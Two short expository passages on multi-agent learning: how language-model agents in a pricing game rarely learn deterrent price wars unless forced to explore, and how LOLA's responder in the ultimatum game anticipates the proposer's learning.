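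Matching a price cut is also much milder than the fights in the chain-store game. A longer and more costly price war would have deterred the cheating rival and recovered its cost, but none of the language models learned to wage one because they hardly ever tried. The models learned price wars when Tran and Yu forced them into the training. In three of four runs, though, they learned them mostly for the situations where the researchers had forced them. Simpler learning programs that try every action eventually found the price war without help.

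An agent that learns by trial and error could fail to build a reputation because it would have to fight several rivals at a loss before it saw one stay away. LOLA's responder avoids this problem in the ultimatum game because it calculates how a rejection would change the proposer's next step before it has ever rejected an offer.
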